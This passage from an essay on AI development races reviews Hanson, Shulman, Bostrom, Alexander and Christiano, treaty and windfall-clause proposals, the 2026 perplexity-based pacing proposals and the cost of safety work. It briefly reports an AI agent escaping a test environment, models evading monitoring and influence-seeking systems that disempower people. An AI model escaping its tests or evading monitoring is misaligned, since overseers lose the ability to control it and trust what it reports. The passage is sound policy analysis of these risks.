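Colonists also gain a great deal by building tougher seeds. Hanson calculated that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. Halving a constant hazard changes a seed's chance of arriving to the square root of what it was, so one in a trillion becomes one in a million, and a second halving makes it one in a thousand.

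Hanson wrote the paper to explain why we see no aliens. He suggested that a wave of colonization could leave behind large quiet regions full of unused resources, with an occasional untouched star like ours. Bostrom cited the paper for a gloomier point, that even if the law perfectly protected everyone's existing property, the rest of the universe would go to whoever was willing to waste the most on getting there.

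One reply is that colonists with better values could travel as fast as anyone else and wait to use the stars for good lives until the frontier had moved out of reach. The instructions to do this would add almost no weight to a craft that already has to carry a huge technical library. A tiny handicap would also have limited time to compound, because the universe is expanding and only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached. The colonists would still have to keep their purpose over an enormous number of generations. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

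### What uploads gain by accepting deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how competition might quickly remove one value, an upload's concern for its own survival. He defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and thought such groups would usually outcompete uploads who wanted to go on living.

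Workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A superorganism could save one member's state at her best moment, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. If an ordinary upload averaged 40 percent of her peak output over a full day (an invented figure), this would get two and a half times as much work from the same computer. Shulman expected severalfold gains on jobs shorter than about an hour. For longer jobs, the superorganism could save a new state once a copy had learned the background.

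He believed that experiments might matter even more. A superorganism could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the ones that did best and delete the rest. It could also alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would damage the mind, but a few might improve it, and the superorganism could build the next generation from those. Uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

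Frequent deletion also keeps the group united. Copies that live separately gradually come to want different things, but they have little time to diverge if each works only briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved mind replaces it.

Shulman argued that some people already have suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman acknowledged that this is not quite the same as dying so that a sibling copy can use the computer. But he did not need the attitude to be common, because a few willing people could be copied without limit.

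### How markets and rival states would select for it

If uploads earn only enough to pay for their hardware, even a modest productivity advantage is decisive. The more productive superorganism can pay more for computers, which raises the price until uploads who insist on surviving can no longer afford to run.

A superorganism can also profit from improvements even with little legal protection. When training makes an upload better at her job, unlimited copying would soon drive down the price of her work and eliminate the gain. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying to keep the price up, and could spend the profit on more experiments.

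A country could forbid all this, although Shulman suspected it might need superorganisms to enforce the ban. The ban would also slow its growth. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a rival without a ban could soon have overwhelming military power, so countries with bans would have to drop them or accept its dominance.

To show how superorganisms and societies of individuals differ militarily, Shulman describes a conflict in which either side can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. In a society of individuals who want to live, attacking means each member accepts a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies of the kind it deletes and replaces all the time. If its economy doubled every month, it could regain its old size in a little over three months.

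Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear that the superorganism lacks. But the example somewhat favors attacking, because it assumes that the first strike works and that the attacker keeps enough saved minds and industry to rebuild. A superorganism that doubted either assumption would have reason to fear losing its whole project, and might be as cautious as anyone else.

### A worse dictator or a better treaty

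Shulman argued that a ruler could copy one loyal mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with enough copies to watch every resident individually. Regularly replacing the watchers would prevent them from changing their minds. They could enforce either a liberal constitution or a totalitarian state that nobody could ever overthrow. Shulman concluded that such superorganisms increase the risk of a singleton with terrible values.

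The same loyalty could help rivals escape the competition that Bostrom feared. Shulman imagined two states that distrust each other but both want to ban a dangerous technology. Each is run by copies from a different superorganism. They set up joint inspection teams with members from both sides. Each member can raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages that leave no room for codes. The teams also return regularly to an earlier saved state, which erases any secrets they have seen. Each side can then let inspectors in without helping its rival prepare an attack. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world.

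Shulman recognised that competition might make the uploads quite inhuman before they managed to end it, and that the settlement would then preserve whatever values they had left. He suggested selecting and testing the earliest uploads carefully so that the superorganisms that grew from them would start with decent values.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that contracts, property rights and trade could provide most of the same gains. Before it is copied, an upload can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Farmers lived for centuries knowing they would starve if their land failed, and they accepted this without being devoted to a superorganism. Uploads would need property law anyway to stop other families of copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it within a family would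 cost little extra.

He also thought that shared values were hard to maintain, especially in large groups. A brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Repeatedly restarting everyone from one saved mind loses what the copies learned in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge the copies again. The best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than a specialist. And since evolution has already made people fairly good at loyal teamwork, making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that upload organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

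This is convincing for ordinary business, where a court can enforce the contract, but less so for the war example, because hostile states have no court above them. A commenter on the post also objected that members of a superorganism only have to rank its leaders' orders above their own lives, and can disagree about everything else. That would be easier to maintain than the full sharing of values that Hanson criticised, and it would still let members specialise.

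### Alexander's Moloch

The best-known popular statement of the general idea is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes its title from a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The essay collects many examples of collective action problems, which the Language Log blog post *"Moloch's bargain"?* describes as instances of a game-theoretic race to the bottom.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food is scarce. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art. The survivors' lives are still as hard as before, because all their rivals have given up art too.

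Alexander asked why human life isn't already like this, and suggested four restraints. People currently have more resources than they need to survive. Bodies have limits, so an overworked slave produces less. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. And people coordinate, mostly through governments and social codes. He thought technology would weaken the first three, for instance by creating workers who never sleep or making human workers unnecessary. That would leave coordination, which he, like Bostrom, hoped a superintelligence with human values would eventually provide.

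His list usefully adds to Bostrom's argument by giving observers something to check before uploads exist. It is weaker as evidence that things are getting worse, because many of the traps he describes have lasted for centuries while living standards rose, and governments have dismantled some of them. His account of authority is also too simple. He presented a monarch as outside all competition, but monarchs have to keep generals and officials on their side, and bad incentives at court can ruin a country as easily as bad incentives in a market.

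### Can law hold back selection?

Bostrom returned to these problems in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where he put more weight on institutions. If new minds receive an income from a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will take over, and the population will grow until the pool can barely support it. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, requiring parents to provide for their own offspring would avoid this. In *Superintelligence 18*, Grace disagreed with Bostrom's suggestion that most humans might end up very poor and living on their savings. She thought they would do well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and did not multiply too quickly.

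A reader of that page proposed treating an upload and all its copies as a single legal family, with fixed voting rights and one basic income. Anyone who made copies would have to divide their own family's resources among them. Someone else objected that this assumes an authority strong enough to protect the less efficient families from the more efficient ones, which amounts to a singleton. Within one country, an ordinary state would be enough, since governments already protect pensioners from people who are far more productive. The objection becomes serious when states compete with one another, which is also where Bostrom had placed the problem.

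History provides some evidence of how tightly states compete. Assadi's main example of competition overriding choice is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. It took thousands of years for nearly everyone to become a farmer. Many modern countries, by contrast, keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives heavy restrictions on nuclear power as an example, but admits that it is controversial.

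He gives two reasons why this slack may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, but they cannot grow forever on limited resources. And technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to displace the others before conditions change again. If progress slowed, selection could catch up. The period of fastest change might therefore be safer from this danger than the stagnation after it. Uploads could break this pattern, because they might go through many generations between major inventions.

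AI could also make it easier to keep values from changing. Assadi points out that AI systems need not die and be replaced by successors who disagree with them, and that owners might reset systems whose goals drifted. Whether this is good depends on whose values the systems preserve.

He also offers a rough way to estimate the danger. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 60 percent chance that separate powers then fail to coordinate, and, if they do fail, a 60 percent chance that defence gives no strong advantage. The chance that all three protections fail is about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, and 22 percent is a minimum only if competition always decides the future once all three have failed. But anyone who considers the scenario negligible has to be very confident in at least one of the protections.

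### Disempowerment without uploads

Most of these arguments depend on minds that copy themselves, but Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) assumes only ordinary machine learning. Christiano expected AI to become very good at achieving what people can measure, such as less reported crime, and less good at achieving what they actually want, such as less crime. Companies and governments would compete using these systems, and people would gradually lose the ability to correct course. He also described a worse possibility, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. Assadi hesitantly counts that possibility as an example of a future shaped by competition.

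In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this argument to whole institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to cooperate. If AI can do these jobs better, organisations that rely on it will tend to outcompete those that insist on humans, and the need to keep people satisfied will fade. Losses of human influence in one area can cause losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

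This version makes the slow pace of selection less reassuring, because change does not depend on reproduction. A company can replace its staff within a few years, and its competitors can copy the decision even faster. Law also becomes a less dependable remedy, because the people who want it would be losing bargaining power at the same time. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the related danger that human-level AI might concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but he presents it as a tail risk.

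Critics of the claim that humans would gradually lose power tend to ask why people with obedient and very capable AI systems would let it happen. Those people could ask the systems where a policy was leading, and use them to negotiate with others who shared their concern. Owners of capital, including ordinary pension funds, would also keep a source of power that doesn't depend on work. These are good objections to the claim that humans would lose power without noticing, but they are weaker against the claim that competition would push people to give it up knowingly. A government may know that replacing its officials with AI will make it less answerable to its citizens, and do it anyway because a rival already has.

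The objection about ownership also assumes that property rights survive when most owners contribute nothing beyond what they own. States with large oil revenues are a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens' work. Norway, which was a well-established democracy before it found oil, shares the money widely, while several other oil states have remained autocratic. If AI revenues work similarly, a lot depends on how strong a country's institutions are before its government stops needing its workers.

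## Proposals to prevent or defuse a race

Many of the dangers described so far arise because rivals cannot trust one another to hold back. The people who described these dangers also proposed remedies, from treaties between governments to promises by single companies. In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work.

A unanimous strategy, such as a worldwide agreement never to build a dangerous machine, fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most voters, legislators or countries. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a particular task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies unworkable. Movements sometimes win majorities, but he expected that to take decades and enormous effort. He preferred a local strategy of building a safe AI before anyone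 built an unsafe one.

Enforcement can change how much cooperation a proposal needs. A ban that collapses as soon as one country cheats needs every country to comply, but a majority is enough if it can find and stop the cheats. Yudkowsky's own preference, for a team to set out to build safe AI first, has the drawback of adding another team to the race.

### Agreements between states

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that countries have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a limited threat, because deterrence has been fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. A country that builds an AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts every other country at risk, either through an accident or by dominating them afterwards.

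They also thought such a treaty would be harder to reach. Each advance in AI brings large economic and humanitarian gains, so politicians would have to give up present benefits to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger. An outright ban would seem to require strong evidence of very high near-term risk. Shulman and Armstrong saw more promise in an agreement that let AI development continue under stricter safety rules, with all the powers sharing the benefits.

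Verification was the other difficulty. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large, recognisable equipment that a nuclear programme needs, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every member's territory. Other countries can punish a state that secretly builds a bomb, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

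Inspectors therefore have to find a secret project before it finishes, so the same inspections give less protection when AI progresses faster. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a project each month, one that needs two years has an 8 percent chance of staying hidden until it finishes, while one that needs six months has a 53 percent chance.

Large computing facilities have since become easier for inspectors to find. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes his company OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as buying huge amounts of computing power and pushing to build data centres all around the world, and buildings of that size are hard to hide. Inspectors would still have to work out what the computers inside were doing, and a limit on hardware would not restrict improvements in method. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone from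 the AI evaluator METR who thinks that more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

Tomasik made a broader case for cooperation, which he thought could be promoted through stronger international institutions, more trade, better research on what causes arms races, and efforts to reduce nationalism, as well as arms control. He pointed out that Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared which government won. He suspected that direct research on AI safety was a better use of donations, but thought cooperation was worth supporting for people who did not want to fund that research.

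He also reported a discouraging finding by Ted Greenwood, who studied nuclear arms control. Greenwood found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technical change it wanted and was able to make. The most any treaty had done was limit the number of separately aimed warheads on existing Soviet missiles. Greenwood later thought the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it removed one use of a known technology and did not stop technical development. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that countries would never manage to verify a ban on AI-driven weapons.

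Tomasik replied that countries had banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. But states tend to sign treaties about weapons they can do without, so these bans are poor evidence about a technology that every government wants. Greenwood's record is also weak evidence, because it covers only a few decades of superpower rivalry, and neither superpower thought that building a better missile might accidentally kill its own population. If governments came to believe that about AI, they would have a reason to hold back that the superpowers lacked in the missile talks.

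Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" sponsored by the United Nations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Members would commit to building only systems meant to benefit everyone. Compliance would be even harder to inspect than compliance with a limit on research, because inspectors can count computers but have no reliable test for benevolence. States have not adopted anything like it.

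### Fewer teams, or a machine to stop the race

Another approach is to merge the competitors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom favoured collaboration because partners have less reason to hurry, can spend more on safety, and are less likely to fight over the result. He thought collaboration could range from small teams joining forces to one large international project.

A merger has to include nearly everyone to end a race. If four out of five teams merge, they still have to beat the fifth. If governments took over the leading private projects, as Tomasik expected, they might merge the companies within each country, but the countries would still compete. Governments also normally use competition law to stop large rivals from merging, because customers benefit from competition. A project with no rivals would hold the kind of monopoly that worried Shulman and Armstrong.

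In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems across the world and in control of a large force of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and would prevent anyone from building technology that threatened its mission. It would also be strongly reluctant to do anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

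The AI nanny would give people time to think, but building it would require solving much of the original problem first. Its designers would have to make an enormously powerful machine follow its instructions for two centuries, including the instruction to give up control. Rival states would also want to write those instructions, so a plan to build a nanny could start the race it was supposed to prevent. Shulman and Armstrong's abstract includes the milder idea of using early AI systems to enforce safety rules, but there it depends on some powers already having a decisive advantage.

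### Smaller prizes for winning

Bostrom's "common good principle", also from *Superintelligence*, is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that companies could begin with a windfall clause, a promise to share with everyone any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Hardly any firm expects such profits, so making the promise costs almost nothing.

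Bostrom and colleagues gave two further reasons to share. One is fairness, because a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk and so should get part of the benefit. The other is insurance. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people would be better off with a guaranteed share than with a small chance of getting everything. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

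Providing a large income for everyone could take only a small share of total wealth. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5 percent of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year.

The insurance argument for sharing the gains weakens as one country becomes more likely to win. Two countries with equal chances lose nothing on average by agreeing to split the gains evenly. If one of them comes to have a 95 percent chance of winning, the same agreement cuts its expected share from 95 percent to 50 percent. A sharing agreement is therefore much easier to reach early, when the gains still seem hypothetical.

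The 2013 race model shows how sharing could make teams more careful. Take two teams with full enmity, no information about capabilities and μ = 1, which each choose a safety level of 0.50. Now suppose that a successful winner must give a share *t* of its gains to the loser. Winning in the rival's place becomes less valuable, and setting a team's gain from cutting corners equal to its cost gives

s = (1 − t) / (2(1 − 2t))

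up to the maximum of 1. If the winner hands over a quarter of its gains, safety rises to 0.75. If it hands over a third, both teams choose total safety, and each can expect a payoff of 0.50, twice what it could expect without the deal. Both would therefore do well to sign beforehand.

The effect of sharing the prize depends on who receives it. If the winner gave the same share to people outside the race, safety would stay at 0.50, because the prize would be smaller but the winner would also have less to lose from an accident, and the two effects cancel. A windfall clause that pays all of humanity would therefore do little to make a race between two companies safer, because the losing company would receive almost nothing. It could do more in a race between countries. A country with a sixth of the world's people would get a sixth of the money, although the money may not help if the country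 mainly fears its rival's power.

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled the race as an all-pay contest in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In such a contest, every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. They concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part, so the number of teams would never be very large. An intermediate prize, for AI that is useful but falls short of the final goal, would make it more likely that someone reaches that goal, so public control would become more urgent. They recommended taxing AI and using public procurement, in which a government buys AI on its own terms and can reward teams that cooperate.

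A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how taxing the prize could slow a race. Suppose the prize is worth $36 billion, and a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on research. Entering also costs each team a fixed $3 billion. In equilibrium, three equal teams enter and spend $8 billion each on research. A 50 percent tax on the prize makes it unprofitable for the third team to enter, and the other two spend $4.5 billion each. Total research spending falls from $24 billion to $9 billion. The tax would thus reduce both the speed of the race and the number of teams, but it would not directly make the remaining teams more careful.

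A country that taxed only its own developers would mostly help foreign ones. Procurement could also backfire, because a government that buys AI for its armed forces may want it sooner.

In practice, the prize for winning the race has grown. OpenAI tried something like a windfall clause in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. The company gave up the cap in its restructuring, which it completed in late October 2025 according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

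### Promises by developers

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Under the race-avoidance principle, teams should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Another principle closely follows Bostrom's common good principle. Hassabis of DeepMind was among the signatories. The race-avoidance principle addresses the right problem, but it does not define corner-cutting, and nobody checks whether the signatories comply.

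OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

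If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor at its most dangerous moment, and the leader would be further ahead. Both changes usually reduce the risk in the 2013 model. In Yudkowsky's terms this is a local strategy, because only one company has to act. The race would continue if a third developer were close behind.

The Charter's wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to be sceptical on both counts. By the time a rival has an even chance, OpenAI may think its own chance is just as good and say that nobody is ahead. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI had to compete with other developers before its pledge to stop could apply.

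It is unclear whether the clause still applies. According to Not For Private Gain, it survived the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that left it out and said only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may be right in practice, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company had added a weaker promise without openly withdrawing the stronger one.

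Karpf, writing in September 2026, thought Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-conscious developer, so this was roughly the situation the clause describes, but OpenAI went on competing. OpenAI could say that Anthropic did not qualify or that AGI was not close enough, and no outsider has the authority to overrule it.

In January 2018, GoodAI offered $15,000 in a contest for proposals on avoiding the dangers of an AI race. The prize-winning entries included a classification of global solutions by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a proposal by Gordon Worley for developers to regulate themselves. A contest can attract people from outside the small circle that wrote most of the earlier papers. But GoodAI could not make the leading companies adopt the winning ideas, and lack of adoption had also been the main weakness of the existing proposals.

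### Does talk of a race make one more likely?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that the language of racing is itself dangerous. A race could encourage developers to cut corners and raise the risk of conflict, and talk of a race can help start one, because a government that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to join in. The paper shared the best paper award at a major conference on AI and ethics.

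A false belief about a rival's strength has fuelled an arms race before. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The United States was actually ahead, but the belief helped to justify a large American build-up, to which the Soviet Union then had to respond.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to use alternatives to the race framing, such as describing AI as a shared priority for global good, and to draw attention to existing international cooperation. Many AI researchers work with foreign colleagues and publish their results, so this would be at least as accurate as describing AI development as a race between countries.

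Tomasik had already considered whether warning about a race was dangerous. A friend told him that governments might take the idea seriously and start racing earlier. He thought the risk was small, since powerful AI was already familiar from films. He also argued that governments could not design inspections for a technology they had not thought about, and that considering the problem decades ahead would give them time to negotiate before they lost much ground. But he remained open to encouraging international cooperation without telling governments why.

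One objection to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that competition exists whatever people call it. They partly accepted this, noting that companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, quotes a 2017 Chinese strategy that aims to build a "first mover advantage" and Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world. Western researchers would not change either government's plans by avoiding the word "race". But officials often have to guess what their rivals intend, and a misleading word can make those guesses less accurate.

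Horowitz also doubted that AI resembles a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses. If companies develop most of it for ordinary customers, he argued, military uses will spread quickly and being first will bring less advantage. Many countries might then compete, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. The leaders could keep their advantage for longer if the important military systems come from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing.

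Even an early lead may not last. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. How each navy used the invention mattered more than who had it first. But Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task. His argument is much less reassuring about an AI that could work out its own best use.

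Agreement does not become easier as AI spreads to more countries. According to an article excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2018), more countries would have a stake in regulating AI, but more would also have reasons to act independently.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the same think tank, argued in an article excerpted by CNAS (2019) that the real danger to a country is that the perception of a race will make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he also objected to the term "arms race", which scholars normally reserve for rivals whose military spending rises unusually fast. He found military spending on AI too small to qualify.

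Defence budgets are fair evidence about whether armies are racing, but they do not settle whether companies are. Private developers can cut corners to beat one another while those budgets stay flat. By 2026 the people running those companies used the language of racing to argue for restraint, so it evidently does not push everyone who uses it towards speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a commercial "race to the bottom" and hoped to replace it with a race to be the safest.

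### The pacing proposals of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI companies themselves revived several of the old ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had long thought that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a company could succeed while being careful. He now wanted the whole field to go more slowly. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, responded favourably.

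In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure the pace. Companies would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If that probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. They usually report its logarithm, known as the loss.

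Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI said its own caution had already set it back in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

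Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

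凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic had evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks had contributed to some recent incidents. He suggested also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring,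 and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with equal perplexity, overall ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and a year's advance would take about 23 months. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only in ways that don't lower perplexity. The slowdown would probably be smaller if they moved their researchers and computers to reinforcement learning.

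Companies would also have to agree on which unit of text to count. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic splits each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4, although the two predictions are equally good. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would remove this discrepancy.

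Shulman and Armstrong described the harder problems in 2011. A company measures its own loss on models that nobody outside it can see, so verification depends on its honesty unless inspectors get access. Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer that refused to join could keep going while the others waited, so without enforcement the proposal is close to one of Yudkowsky's unanimous strategies.

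Karpf objected to any self-regulation by the industry. He agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but noted that Anthropic was ahead, and the leading company gains most from a rule that slows everyone down. OpenAI's support makes pure self-interest a less complete explanation, though both companies would benefit if the rules kept newer competitors out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A law could provide the checks and penalties that OpenAI's proposal lacks, at least within one country.

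Governments would have to reach an agreement to cover developers in other countries. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. An incident channel requires very little inspection and could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The two governments have not announced a joint limit on capabilities, which would require a great deal of inspection.

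## Does safety work slow a developer down?

OpenAI's leaders wanted shared limits because they expected a cautious company to fall behind its rivals. Most arguments about the dangers of racing depend on the same assumption. If precautions didn't put a developer at a disadvantage, rivals could race at full speed and still take them all. Since 2019, researchers have built models that vary this assumption, and a few developers have measured the overhead of particular precautions.

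### One unit of safety for one unit of score

In the 2013 race model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit, from the first precaution to the last. Real developers, however, can usually start with some precautions that barely slow them down.

Suppose instead that a unit of safety costs *a* units of score. If nobody knows any team's capability, the teams choose

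s = μ/(aen)

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.50 when *a* is 1. If *a* falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety. They are as hostile as before, but cutting corners now gains them too little. If safety work actually helps a team to win, *a* is negative and nobody has a reason to skimp.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. They suggested that the best anyone could do was steer research towards approaches where the gain is small.

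In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong gave two reasons to expect a tradeoff between safety and speed, both concerning the supervision of very fast AI systems. More computing power and more general algorithms speed up progress, but they also make the systems harder for people to follow. Suppose an AI system does 100 days' worth of research in a day, and its supervisors can check only ten days' worth in that time. If they insist on checking everything, the project runs at a tenth of its possible speed. This is a good argument about supervision, but it doesn't apply to precautions such as filtering a chatbot's answers.

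### Time, money and quality

Safety work can affect a developer in at least four ways:

- It can take time, as when a company delays a release to finish testing.
- It can cost money, for example to curate training data or study a system's effects on society.
- It can make the product worse. A self-driving car with a lower top speed is safer but less useful.
- It can make the product better, because customers want systems that reliably do what they ask.

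The first three appear in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. They added that a company may lose revenue by refusing to build something at all, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. They also expected safer systems to be worth more to customers.

Safety work can slow a developer down when it uses resources the developer is short of. A company with spare cash can hire more safety researchers without slowing anyone else down. But if it is short of computing power, every safety test it runs leaves less for its next model.

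Delay only matters if being first brings an advantage, and Askell and colleagues admitted that it might not. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which the first company gets at least a moderate advantage. Companies may cut corners to stay ahead even if the race never ends.

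### When someone rewards safety

Outside rewards can change the result of the earlier example, in which two teams each decide whether to spend a year testing. With a prize worth 10 and a 30 percent risk of an accident if the winner skipped the tests, a team can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
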